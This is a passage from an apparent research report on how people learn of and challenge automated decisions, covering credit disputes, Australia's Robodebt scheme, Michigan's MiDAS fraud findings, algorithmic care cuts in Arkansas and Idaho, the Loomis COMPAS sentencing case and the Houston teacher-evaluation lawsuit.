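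Many people who dispute an item get some kind of correction. In a Federal Trade Commission study published soon after the CFPB's, 1,001 people reviewed their credit reports, and about a quarter found and disputed a potentially important error. Roughly four in five of these got at least one change to a report, and about half saw their credit score change. Their success rate was probably higher than most borrowers', because the researchers helped them recognise errors and prepare disputes.

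Ordinary disputes got less attention. In 2012 the bureaus passed 85 percent of disputes about credit accounts to the company that had supplied the data. They described each dispute with one or two numeric codes, added text in 26 percent of cases, and generally did not forward the documents people had mailed. If a woman sent a bank statement proving that she had paid, the supplier might therefore have received only a code meaning that she disagreed with the balance. The supplier then reviewed its own records. Consumer advocates argued that the bureaus should check suppliers' work instead of relying on it.

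American credit law has made it routine for borrowers to dispute individual facts, but it has done little to encourage challenges to the scoring itself. A successful dispute corrects the data without changing how the lender's model uses them. If the model gives too much weight to a recent move, for example, a borrower can only dispute whether she moved.

There is some indirect evidence that notices lead to disputes. According to myFICO's *A Breakdown of the CFPB's Latest Analysis on Credit Report Disputes*, which summarises a later CFPB study, people with low credit scores accounted for 58 percent of disputes over auto loans and 73 percent of those over student loans. The CFPB suggested that they may check their files more often, possibly after a refusal notice. But people with low scores also have more negative entries to dispute, and errors may be why their scores are low, so they would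 probably dispute more even if lenders sent no notices.

That study can't show how often disputes succeed, either. The CFPB could see which accounts people had disputed and what later happened to those accounts, but it had almost no information about what each dispute concerned. Disputed student loans were more likely to disappear from the records, while disputed auto loans were more often marked as closed and paid in full. A deleted entry might mean that the borrower was right or that the company did not respond.

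Between 2016 and 2024, the share of complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau that concerned credit reporting rose from 46 percent to over 90 percent, according to Georgetown University's *Credit Reporting* (2025). The duty to send refusal letters didn't change in those years, so the letters alone can't explain the rise. Anyone who attributes a later increase in complaints to a new notice law has to rule out whatever caused this one.

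*Null Compliance* reports no known complaints in the first months of New York's law on automated hiring tools. This doesn't show that applicants were satisfied, because they may not have known about the tools or may have seen no point in complaining. The law gives them no right to sue over a missing notice, and the city can only fine the employer, which would not get them the job.

No published study appears to have measured whether disclosing an algorithm makes people more likely to challenge real decisions. This is true for the GDPR, the French rule, Quebec's law, the Canadian directive and the American laws. The strongest evidence would come from an agency that added a sentence disclosing its use of software to a random half of its refusal letters, kept the reasons and appeal instructions the same, and compared the number of appeals from each half.

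New laws offer another chance to measure the effect of notice, if someone collects figures before they take effect. California's notice duty begins on 1 January 2027 for businesses that already use the technology. A researcher could record the number of complaints and requests for human review per 1,000 refusals in 2026, then compare the change in 2027 with the change in a state without such a duty. Counting complaints alone would be misleading, because businesses may stop using the software, as some New York employers did, leaving fewer automated refusals to complain about.

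## Welfare cases: what recipients knew and how challenges began

Four automated systems in Australia and the United States wrongly demanded money from people on benefits, accused them of fraud or cut their care. Inquiries and lawsuits later established that most of these people could see that something had happened, if only when money disappeared, but few could tell which rule had caused it.

### How Robodebt created false debts

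Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme to recover supposed welfare overpayments in Australia. The Department of Human Services began running it in 2015 through Centrelink, its benefits service. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), later investigated it.

Benefits for people with some paid work depended on their earnings in each fortnight, which they reported themselves. The department compared their reports with the annual pay that employers had declared to the tax office, and asked recipients to explain any mismatch. If a recipient did not answer, or could not account for every fortnight, the software spread her pay evenly over the period of employment and recalculated her benefits.

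Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first 13 fortnights of a year, then lost her job and spent the other 13 on benefits with no earnings. She reported everything correctly. Under a simplified rule, her benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$150 a fortnight.

| | While working (13 fortnights) | While on benefits (13 fortnights) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
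| Averaged earnings per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Correct cut in benefits | None, because she received none | A$0 |
| Cut in benefits after averaging | None, because she received none | A$425 |

The false debt is A$425 a fortnight, or A$5,525 in total. The department also charged many people a 10 percent "recovery fee", which would bring her debt to A$6,077.50.

This error depends on the dates of employment. If her employer had told the tax office that she worked for only half the year, the software would have spread her pay over that half, and she would have had no debt. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by Australia's acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, describes a case in which the employer's record had the wrong dates. Ms H said she had left a job in November 2010 and then claimed benefits,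 but the tax office's data showed her working there for the whole financial year. Correct dates did not protect people with irregular shifts, although averaging sometimes worked in their favour.

Before Robodebt, the department found about 300,000 mismatches a year and investigated the 20,000 or so that looked most serious. Its staff could use legal powers to get pay records from employers. Under Robodebt, the department planned about 783,000 checks in 2016–17, and recipients had to find the evidence themselves, sometimes for jobs they had left more than five years earlier.

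Officials had reason to expect false debts. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) mentions a 2014 analysis in which just over 95 percent of debts based on averaging differed from the amounts staff had calculated by hand. Also in 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that such debts might not be consistent with the law.

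### What the letters left out

Recipients knew from the first letter, which enclosed the figures, that the department had compared their reports with tax data. The letter gave them 21 days to go online and "confirm" their income. Glenn found that letters sent before 20 January 2017 omitted the compliance helpline's number and the option to ask for more time. They also did not clearly explain that using the tax office's figure could increase a debt. The online system did not clearly state that it averaged people's pay.

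Mr S, a casual security guard, did what the letter seemed to ask. He checked the annual figure, saw that it was correct and accepted it. The software then averaged the figure and produced a debt of A$3,777.43. The table shows his complaint and four others that Glenn investigated.

| Person | Original debt | Debt after reassessment | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mr S | A$3,777.43 | A$0 | He confirmed his annual pay without realising that the system would average it |
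| Ms H | A$5,874.53 | A$0 | The employment dates were wrong, and the business had changed hands, so she could not get payslips |
| Ms D | A$2,203.24 | A$332.21 | She had her payslips but could not work out how to enter her fortnightly pay |
| Ms G | A$2,914.20 | A$610.07 | The letters went to an online account that she had set up only for health insurance |
| Ms B | A$1,441.64 | A$267.51 | The letters went to her parents' address while she was abroad |

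Together these debts fell from about A$16,200 to A$1,200, a drop of 93 percent. Glenn chose the complaints to illustrate problems, so the drop may not be typical of other debts. The recipients got stuck at different stages. Ms B did not know about the decision, Mr S did not know about the averaging, and Ms D suspected averaging but struggled to correct it.

In a 2015 pilot with 2,600 recipients, about 60 percent did not respond when the department tried to contact them. According to the commission's report, excerpted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, if the same share did not respond in the full Robodebt scheme, three in five checks would have led to debts that were probably inaccurate.

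Public argument focused instead on the roughly 20 percent of first letters sent between July and December 2016 that did not end in a debt, which critics called an error rate. The department objected, and Glenn agreed that asking someone to explain a mismatch is not an error. But the other 80 percent included false debts charged to people who had never opened the letter. The department had not estimated how many debts were too high, so when recipients did not respond, the scheme looked more accurate than it was.

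In early 2017, the department added the helpline number to its letters, sent the first letter by registered post, allowed 28 days from receipt to respond, and stated that the letter was not a demand for payment. It also had staff check cases before the software applied averaging. Averaging still contributed to between 52 and 66 percent of debts over the next three financial years, according to the Attorney-General's Department.

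### Why tribunal rulings did not stop it

People could ask the department to review a debt and then appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could replace the department's decision with its own. In *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, Kyrou (2024) counts 431 first-level decisions between 2016 and 2022 in which the tribunal questioned the legal basis for averaging. In about 114 others, the tribunal accepted averaging in the circumstances of the case.

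Few people got as far as a tribunal decision on averaging. The government eventually repaid about 381,000 people, roughly 700 for every decision that took a position on it. More people must have sought a review than those decisions suggest, since the department reduced some debts itself and some appeals may have been decided on other issues. The department sent debt notices to 126,571 people in 2016, and the Ombudsman's office received 241 complaints about these debts between November 2016 and January 2017.

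In March 2017 a tribunal member, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled that averaging was unlawful because it could not prove that anyone had been overpaid. He had asked the department for its legal arguments and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and it did not answer two of his questions in its written reply. Carney ruled against the scheme four more times that year, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*.

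Carney's rulings cancelled debts only for the people who had appealed. The tribunal held first-level hearings in private and did not publish the decisions. The department could have appealed to the second level, where the tribunal usually did publish, but its lawyers found no grounds. The department also did not mention Carney's rulings to the tribunal in later cases. In May 2018 someone in the department recommended against another appeal because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

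Each recipient's win therefore helped nobody else, and the next recipient had to argue the same point without knowing that others had already won on it. Under Robodebt, the process failed at the last of the five steps from a decision to a successful challenge, even for people who had completed the first four.

The Ombudsman's investigation could have made the legal problem public in April 2017, but Glenn wrote in his report that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available" to the department. The royal commission found that officials had misled his office. The Department of Social Services first withheld its 2014 legal advice, then sent it with the false explanation that the scheme had since changed. For years, ministers cited the Ombudsman's report as evidence that the scheme was sound.

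### How two borrowers of legal aid's time became a threat to the scheme

Two women, represented for free by Victoria Legal Aid, took the department to the Federal Court in 2019, which could issue a public ruling that the department could not ignore. Madeleine Masterton filed her case on 4 February, and five days later the department recalculated her debt. In March, government lawyers advised that she had good prospects of winning. The royal commission concluded that the department's strategy was to avoid a ruling on averaging. SCHUFA made a similar move when it told the CJEU that it had already erased OQ's score.

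Deanna Amato filed a second case in June, and the government again tried to avoid a ruling. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that averaging did not comply with the law. On 19 November 2019 the minister announced that the department would no longer raise debts solely from averaged income. The government conceded Amato's case that month, 32 months after Carney's first ruling.

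Lawyers started a class action on the day of the announcement, and the government settled it in November 2020, on the day set for trial. The government repaid A$746 million and cancelled A$1.751 billion in debts. The settlement also included about A$112 million in compensation, according to the Law Society Journal. Shared equally among the 381,000 people repaid, that would be just under A$300 each. Schneider notes in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that most members of the class action received only nominal payments, and that many people affected by the scheme did not qualify.

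### What followed for ministers and officials

Public criticism was intense by January 2017, but ministers did not stop the scheme. Alan Tudge, then the minister for human services, improved some of its procedures but left averaging in place. He also countered criticism by using information about individual recipients in the media. The royal commission called this an abuse of power. People who had seen this happen to others had a reason not to complain publicly, however well they understood their own debts.

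The commission began work in August 2022, after a change of government. It heard from the mothers of two young men who had been caught up in the scheme and died by suicide. Its report, published in July 2023, criticised several senior figures:

- Scott Morrison, who took the proposal to cabinet in 2015 and later became prime minister, allowed cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why an earlier warning about the law had disappeared.
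- Stuart Robert, the minister when the scheme ended, publicly defended the accuracy of the debts with statistics that he knew could not be right.
- Kathryn Campbell, who headed the Department of Human Services, knew that the proposal was misleading but stayed silent.

In a sealed chapter, the commission also referred six people to Australia's anti-corruption agency. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of them, both former officials, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had misled the Department of Social Services while officials were preparing the proposal, and Serena Wilson had misled the Ombudsman. The agency cleared the other four, including Morrison and Campbell, of corrupt conduct. It did not refer anyone for prosecution, partly because a criminal court could not use key admissions made during its investigation.

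These findings came between three and seven years after the scheme stopped. Officials had to explain themselves, but mostly after leaving the jobs in which they could have corrected the problem. The commission treated ministers' wider responsibility for their departments as a matter for Parliament and voters.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that departments say on their websites when they automate decisions and explain in plain language how the process works. This would help people learn that a department automates decisions, but not whether it automated theirs. The commission also wanted people to have a clear way to get decisions reviewed. The Australian Government's *Government response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* accepted all of the recommendations, at least in principle.

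A new tribunal replaced the old one in 2024. Kyrou explains that the new tribunal must publish decisions with significant legal conclusions, can compel a department to attend, and has a senior panel whose decisions other members must usually consider. Kyrou believes these rules would have brought Robodebt to the attention of the tribunal's leaders by March 2017, but acknowledges that the department could still have tried to avoid a ruling by settling a case. Schneider writes that letters about benefit debts still include little information about how a debt arose.

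### Michigan's fraud accusations

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. Until 2015, the software could decide on its own that someone had committed fraud, and it falsely accused nearly 40,000 people. One of its methods, similar to Robodebt's, was to spread a worker's pay over three months, so someone who lost her job halfway through could seem to have hidden wages while claiming benefits.

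The agency sent suspects a short questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether they had intentionally given false information. If they did not reply within ten days, the software treated that as grounds for a finding of fraud. Many of the questionnaires and decisions went to old addresses or to online accounts that people had stopped checking when their benefits ended.

People then had 30 days to appeal. Many learned of the accusation only after the deadline, when the state took their tax refund or part of their wages. The number of timely appeals is therefore a poor measure of how many people accepted the accusation. The penalty could be four times the supposed overpayment, so someone wrongly told to repay $2,000 could owe $10,000 before interest.

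The agency later reviewed its fraud findings and reported in 2017 that 85 percent of the about 40,000 made by software alone were wrong, as were 44 percent of the about 22,600 in which staff had played some part. Findings involving staff were wrong less often, but a notice saying that an employee had helped to decide would still have given people little reason for confidence.

Claimants and a trade union sued in 2015, and in a 2017 settlement the agency agreed to review cases and repay people. In a separate lawsuit, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, the state argued that claimants had sued too late. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the time limit ran from when the state took their money, not from when it issued the notices, which mattered to people who had never seen a notice. In 2022 the court allowed claimants to seek damages for violations of the state constitution,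 and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement.

### Care hours in Arkansas and Idaho

Disabled people in Arkansas noticed a change immediately because they lost help at home. In 2016 the state began using an algorithm to set the hours of care it paid for. Nurses had previously set them using their own judgment. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved.

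Legal Aid of Arkansas heard from many clients with similar cuts. Its lawyers could compare the clients' cases, which an individual client could not do, and learned that assessors were entering answers into a computer that sorted people into categories. Litigation revealed how the categories worked and exposed mistakes in how the software handled cerebral palsy and diabetes.

Idaho cut the care budgets of adults with developmental disabilities in 2011. When their lawyers asked how the state had calculated the new budgets, it said the formula was a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho sued in 2012, and the court made the state disclose the formula. Experts who then examined it found that the state had thrown out many of its old records as unreliable and built the formula from the small set that remained. In 2016 the judge held that the formula produced arbitrary results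 and violated due process.

Both groups knew what care they had received before, so they could tell the new decision was strange. This fits Gules-Guctas's finding that claimants first noticed automated errors as anomalies.

### What the courts said about notice

The Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that a state must tell people why it intends to end their welfare benefits and let them respond, and American courts have required reasons for welfare cuts since then. In the Idaho case, a federal appeals court held in 2015 that the state's notices were inadequate because they announced lower budgets without properly explaining the reduction. A federal judge found similar faults with Arkansas's letters in 2016. In Michigan, a federal appeals court let claimants pursue their claim that the agency had taken their money without adequate notice or a chance to be heard.

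These rulings concern whether recipients were given reasons and a chance to respond. A letter that explained the reduction in hours well enough for someone to dispute it might have met the standard without mentioning software, as a credit refusal notice can in the United States, but adding only "a computer calculated your hours" would not have been enough.

In 2018, an Arkansas state court blocked the algorithm because of a different failure to give notice. The state had not properly told the public that it planned to replace nurses' judgment with a formula, so people lost the chance to object before the rule took effect. Publishing the plan would have given them general awareness when it was most useful, though only if they or their advocates had read the announcement.

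In Australia, Amato's case ended when the government conceded, and the court did not decide what a debt letter must say about automation. The central problem was that the department had no legal basis for the debt, and better wording in the letter would not have changed that.

### Where challenges failed and what restarted them

| System | What stopped most people | What restarted the challenge |
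|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Letters went astray or did not explain averaging; tribunal rulings did not reach other recipients | Press coverage, advocates, and two court cases with free lawyers |
| MiDAS | People did not see the accusation until the deadline to appeal had passed | Seized wages and tax refunds, then lawsuits |
| Arkansas | People knew their hours had fallen but not how the state had set them | Legal aid lawyers who saw the same problem in many clients |
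| Idaho | The state refused to disclose its formula | A court order to disclose it |

Lawyers were important in all four cases because they could see a pattern across clients, demand documents and keep going after an agency corrected one person's file. None of these challenges began because an agency sent a better notice. Most recipients did not need to understand the software, but a few had to reach a lawyer who could find out how it worked.

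The cases also suggest that people can learn the cause of an injury either before or after they recognise the injury itself. Care recipients in Arkansas felt the loss before they learned about the algorithm. Many Australians learned from the news that Centrelink's debts might be wrong, which gave them reason to question their own. Complaints and enquiries to the Ombudsman about Centrelink rose from 835 in July 2016 to 1,563 in January 2017. This news coverage could explain the increase, but the department was also sending far more letters by then, over 20,000 a week according to LSJ.

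### Whether awareness would have prevented the harm

Telling these people about the software would arguably have changed little, because they suffered from unlawful rules and a reversed burden of proof. Robodebt is good evidence for this. For a year before the online system started, staff applied the same approach by hand to about 100,000 mismatches, and their averaging of a recipient's pay could produce the same false debt. The scheme also continued for almost three years after the press had made it notorious.

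Recipients who knew that a decision was wrong could still lack the old payslips needed to prove it. Ms H knew that her employment dates were wrong and told Centrelink so, but it asked for documents from a business that had changed hands. The department could require employers to provide records but had stopped doing so. Returning the burden of proof to the department would have helped her more than any description of the algorithm.

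The objection is weaker for Mr S. If the letter had said that the system would spread his annual pay over every fortnight, he would probably have entered his actual shifts or asked for help. He did not know the basis for the debt, and telling him that software had calculated it would not have explained it.

Suppose 1,000 people would each receive a false debt if they did not respond to a letter, and 600 do not respond. If a clearer letter persuades half of those 600 to reply, and everyone who replies can prove their earnings, the number of false debts falls from 600 to 300. Abolishing averaging would reduce it to zero. The clearer letter would prevent fewer false debts if some of those who reply, like Ms H, cannot find their payslips.

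Secrecy helped keep the unlawful rule in place. Officials removed references to averaging from the proposal that went to cabinet, hid legal advice from the Ombudsman, and avoided appeals that would have led to published rulings. They seem to have expected the scheme to end if the right people learned it was unlawful. Most recipients could not have used the legal advice, but a lawyer or member of parliament could have in 2015, before the department sent most of the letters.

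The cases provide less evidence about trust. The royal commission listed a loss of faith in government among Robodebt's effects, but the people who lost faith had received false demands for money, and some had faced debt collectors. Their reaction can't show how recipients would respond to learning that software had calculated a correct debt.

### Systems that nobody exposed

All four systems, like the one in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, are known because somebody exposed them. They probably differ from the faulty systems that nobody has noticed. Each affected thousands of people, and the losses were large enough for some of them to look for help. A program that wrongly took $5 a month from each claimant, or rejected first-time applicants who had nothing to compare the decision with, would be much less likely to reach a court.

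Agencies that send clear notices may also be missing from the record. For example, two agencies' programs might make the same mistake. One agency explains its calculation, 50 people complain in the first month, and staff correct the program. The other explains nothing, and the mistake continues for three years until a newspaper finds it. Only the second becomes a famous case, so studying famous cases would make it seem that complaints never work, even though they worked at the first agency.

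Lawyers feature in every known case partly because historians rely on the documents that lawsuits produce. Their presence in these cases does not show that people with lawyers usually win, since cases that lawyers turned down or settled privately leave little trace.

An auditor could get a fairer picture by choosing benefit systems at random, whether or not anyone had complained about them. The auditor would then recalculate a sample of each system's decisions by hand and ask the people affected what they had understood and whether they had appealed. Michigan's review rechecked fraud findings by hand but did not put these questions to claimants, and it took place only after claimants had sued.

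## Sentencing and employment cases: knowing of a score but not how it was made

Most people in the welfare cases did not know how an agency had reached its decision until lawyers found out. Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, knew before his sentencing that a program had rated him a high risk, and he had a list of the answers it used. He could not find out how the program turned those answers into a score, and he lost his appeal in 2016. A year later, Houston teachers with a similar complaint about their performance scores had more success in federal court.

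### What Loomis knew about his score

According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge then ordered a background report that included an assessment from COMPAS, a program made by Northpointe.

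COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to score three risks from 1 to 10: misconduct before trial, any new crime and a violent crime. Loomis scored high on all three. The scores come from comparing a defendant with a group of people who have similar data, so they do not measure how likely that particular defendant is to reoffend. The report included a warning against using them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long.

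The prosecutor used the COMPAS scores anyway. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community", and refused probation because of the seriousness of the crime, his record and the scores. His two sentences totaled six years in prison and five years under supervision.

Loomis could read 21 questions and answers about his record in the COMPAS report, including one that listed 12 arrests. Neither he nor the judge could see how much each answer counted, because Northpointe treats the formula as a trade secret. David Thompson, an expert witness for the defense, testified that the court did not even know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

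### Why he lost

Loomis argued that the scores violated due process in three ways, the first being that they denied him his right to a sentence based on accurate information. In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), the US Supreme Court had ruled against a death sentence that rested partly on a report the defence had not seen, and Loomis thought a secret formula was just as bad. The Wisconsin Supreme Court replied that he had seen the same assessment as the judge, could check the answers, and could argue that other facts showed the scores were wrong. That reply addresses hidden facts but not the hidden calculation, since a defendant can confirm that police arrested him 12 times without knowing whether 12 arrests should give him an 8 or a 5.

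He also argued that a prediction about a group cannot support an individual's sentence. Wisconsin's corrections department explains that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failed supervision will get a medium or high score for violence even if he has never been violent. The court accepted that a sentence determined by the score might be unlawful, but thought the score could help a judge who also considered other evidence.

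His third argument was about gender. Loomis believed COMPAS gave him a higher score for being a man, while the state said it only compared men with other men. The court did not settle who was right. It held that using gender made the predictions more accurate, and that Loomis had not proved the judge relied on his gender.

The sentencing judge later said he would have given the same sentence without COMPAS, and the court concluded that he had given the scores "little or no weight". This is hard to reconcile with his remarks at sentencing, when he listed the scores among his reasons. Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if nobody had mentioned COMPAS, which did not help Loomis's case.

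No justice dissented, but Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that the court's own lack of understanding of COMPAS was "a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and got few answers. The court had also refused, over her objection, to accept a brief from Northpointe.

### The warnings to judges

The court restricted how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and the scores may not be the deciding factor in whether he can live safely under supervision outside prison. Judges must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Any background report with a COMPAS assessment must now warn that:

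- Northpointe's claim of secrecy has prevented disclosure of how COMPAS weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet checked it on a Wisconsin population, and such tools need constant monitoring and updating.
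- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

A judge who reads the warnings learns to be careful but not what to do with a particular score. Even knowing that COMPAS may overrate the risk of minority defendants, she can't tell whether a defendant's 8 should be a 7 or a 4.

*Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested the warnings on 878 Americans with jury experience, who considered fifty real cases. According to Max Planck Law's summary, the warnings changed people's estimates of the risk of reoffending and their confidence, but not their bail decisions. People also got no better at identifying the defendants who reoffended within two years. Simplifying the warnings' wording and adding that the predictions were not very accurate made essentially no difference.

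Judges might respond differently because they have more experience and must justify their decisions. They may also fear blame for releasing someone with a high score. A field trial of another risk score, the Public Safety Assessment, suggests that judges do not simply follow such scores. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) found in preliminary data that giving a judge the score had little overall effect on decisions before trial. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), on the same tool in Dane County, Wisconsin, found that when the judge and the tool disagreed, the tool's recommendation tended to be harsher. Neither paper tested warnings, but if judges give scores little weight, warning them about the scores would make little difference to their decisions.

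*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that the court was right to worry about COMPAS but wrong to expect judges' discretion to solve the problem, because there is little evidence that it does. This criticism seems right for the warnings. The duty to give independent reasons may be more effective, because an appeal court can check whether a judge gave any. But a judge could still let a score influence her and then find other reasons for the sentence.

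### The dispute over racial bias

On 23 May 2016, seven weeks before the ruling, the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. It found that Black defendants were far more likely than White defendants to be wrongly rated high-risk, while White defendants were more likely to be wrongly rated low-risk. The reporters compared thousands of scores with what defendants later did, which they could do without knowing the formula.

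Northpointe replied that ProPublica had chosen the wrong measure of fairness. Northpointe considered the scores fair because a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending for Black and White defendants. Both sides could be right about the numbers, as this invented example shows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People scored | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 250 |
| People rated high risk | 500 | 200 |
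| Share of high-risk people who reoffend | 350 of 500 (70%) | 140 of 200 (70%) |
| Share of people who do not reoffend but were rated high risk | 150 of 500 (30%) | 60 of 750 (8%) |
| Share of people who reoffend but were rated low risk | 150 of 500 (30%) | 110 of 250 (44%) |

A high rating means the same thing in both groups, but a person in group A who will not reoffend is almost four times as likely to get one as someone in the other group who won't. Researchers soon proved that an imperfect score can't make all three percentages equal if the groups reoffend at different rates. Someone has to choose which kind of equality matters most. Northpointe's measure is more useful to a judge reading a score than to a defendant who has been wrongly rated.

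The analysis made COMPAS a public issue, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court cited it when explaining concerns about race. The analysis was of little use to Loomis, who had not argued that the scores were racially biased. A group's error rates also can't show whether one person's score is wrong.

### What changed after the ruling

Wisconsin's lower courts have to follow the ruling, as *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025) notes. Defence lawyers can therefore cite the required warnings and appeal if a judge treats a score as decisive. But judges may still consider COMPAS, and Northpointe did not have to reveal its formula to Loomis or anyone else. Freeman (2016), in *Algorithmic Injustice*, argued that the court had failed to protect defendants' due process rights. In 2017, the US Supreme Court declined Loomis's request to hear the case.

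### The Houston teachers

From 2011 to 2015, Houston's school district rated teachers partly with the Educational Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS), a program from the software company SAS. It compared the progress of a teacher's pupils in standardised tests with the state average, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. Teachers who scored below −2 were rated "well below" average. A teacher at −2.01 therefore got a worse rating than one at −1.99, although the difference between their scores was meaningless.

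*Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, describes how the school district made low scores an official ground for not renewing teachers' contracts. The school district also aimed to keep no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective, and judged principals partly on whether it met this goal.

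Teachers knew their scores, which pupils the scores covered and the general method, but they could not check the calculation because SAS kept it secret even from the district. The district admitted that it did not verify the scores and that no teacher could reproduce her own. The teachers' expert also failed to reproduce the scores, despite having far more access to the code than a teacher would get.

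The district would not promptly correct even a known mistake. It explained that it would have to pay SAS to rerun the whole analysis, which might change every other teacher's score. A teacher therefore needed the data behind everyone else's scores to be sure of her own.

The judge relied on *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration* (1982), a case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after a laboratory found traces of cocaine in their urine. The samples no longer existed when the controllers wanted to test them. An appeals court ruled that due process required giving the controllers a chance to run their own tests, and that hearing about the laboratory's methods and questioning its director was not enough. The Houston judge held that teachers likewise needed a chance to test their scores.

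The district objected that the Constitution did not entitle teachers to put SAS out of business by exposing its secrets. The judge agreed that SAS could keep its secrets, but said that the district then could not use the scores for decisions as serious as dismissal. The district therefore bore the consequences of secrecy, which had fallen on the defendant in the Wisconsin case.

The ruling only allowed this claim to go to trial. The judge rejected the teachers' other claims, including that it was irrational to use EVAAS at all. Under the ruling, a school district may use a crude measure of good teaching, but teachers must be able to check that it has been calculated correctly.

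The district settled the case before trial in October 2017, agreeing to stop using EVAAS to evaluate teachers and to pay $237,000 of the union's legal fees, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017). The district had ended its contract with SAS in 2016. The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement effectively ended dismissals based on such scores in Houston because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standards.

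| | Loomis | Houston teachers |
|---|---|---|
| What they knew | Three scores and 21 answers about his record | Their scores, their lists of pupils and the general method |
| What they could not check | How COMPAS weighed the answers, and whom it compared him with | The calculation, and the data on other teachers' pupils |
| Role of the score | One of several stated reasons for refusing probation | An official ground for ending contracts |
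| What they asked for | A new sentencing hearing | An order against using the scores to end contracts |
| Result | The sentence stood, and judges got warnings | The claim could go to trial, and the district settled |

The teachers got more protection for their jobs than Loomis did for his liberty. The role of the score probably explains much of the difference. Houston's school district also said that the score was only one factor, but its own targets and policies made that hard to believe. Loomis had no comparable documents, and his judge said afterwards that the score had not mattered. The teachers could also rely on a precedent about testing evidence, while the precedents Loomis cited were about being allowed to see it.

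### Understanding a decision and testing it

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, argues that people can learn from an explanation why an organisation made a decision, but they need evidence to show that the decision was wrong. A woman who is refused a loan because of her debts may understand the reason but still be unable to tell whether the lender calculated those debts correctly or treated similar applicants the same way.

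A person who learns the ground for a decision may still be unable to test it, which she needs to do to challenge the decision successfully. Specific reasons can make a decision seem fairer, as they did in Henning and Langenbach's experiment, without making it easier to test.

Stewart collected 168 legal disputes over algorithms from 2012 to 2025. In the disputes that had ended, people with at least some access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, while people without access succeeded in 1 of 11. For those with access, the quality of the organisation's explanation made almost no difference to whether they succeeded.

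The gap is too large to accept without question. Stewart acknowledges that strong cases may be more likely both to get access and to win. The coding could also exaggerate the gap. In borderline cases, Stewart counted people as having access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, which is easier for people with strong cases. One person did all the coding, and the paper's tables give both 11 and 13 as the number of finished cases without access. Stewart also presents Loomis as someone without access, although Loomis had his scores and many of the answers used to produce them.

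Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, make the distinction more exact. Suppose a lender wants to refuse anyone whose chance of default, *p*(*x*), is above a threshold *τ*, where *x* stands for the facts about the applicant. The lender doesn't know the true *p* and may have the wrong *x*, so it compares *τ* with an estimate its model makes from the lender's records. If the threshold is 20 percent and people like the applicant default 15 percent of the time, the lender will wrongly refuse her when its model estimates 25 percent.

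They argue that common explanation methods can at best reveal that a model makes mistakes about people similar to her. To overturn her own refusal she needs one of three kinds of evidence:

- The lender has wrong information about her, and correcting it would change the decision.
- Other models that are just as well supported reach different conclusions about her.
- The lender ignored a fact that would outweigh the prediction.

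### Letting people query the program

Stewart proposes letting people enter changed information into the program to see how the score changes. After an unfavourable decision, a person would have 30 days to request access and could then run up to 50 queries on the version of the program that scored her. She would see the results but not the formula. If a small change that should not matter moved her from refusal to acceptance, or by more than 15 percentile points, she would have grounds for appeal, and the organisation would have to justify the difference.

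If the company itself explains how different data would have changed the result, as the CJEU suggested in CK's case, it can choose which changes to mention. A lender could tell a woman that she needed a higher income and leave out that she would also have got the loan if she had been younger.

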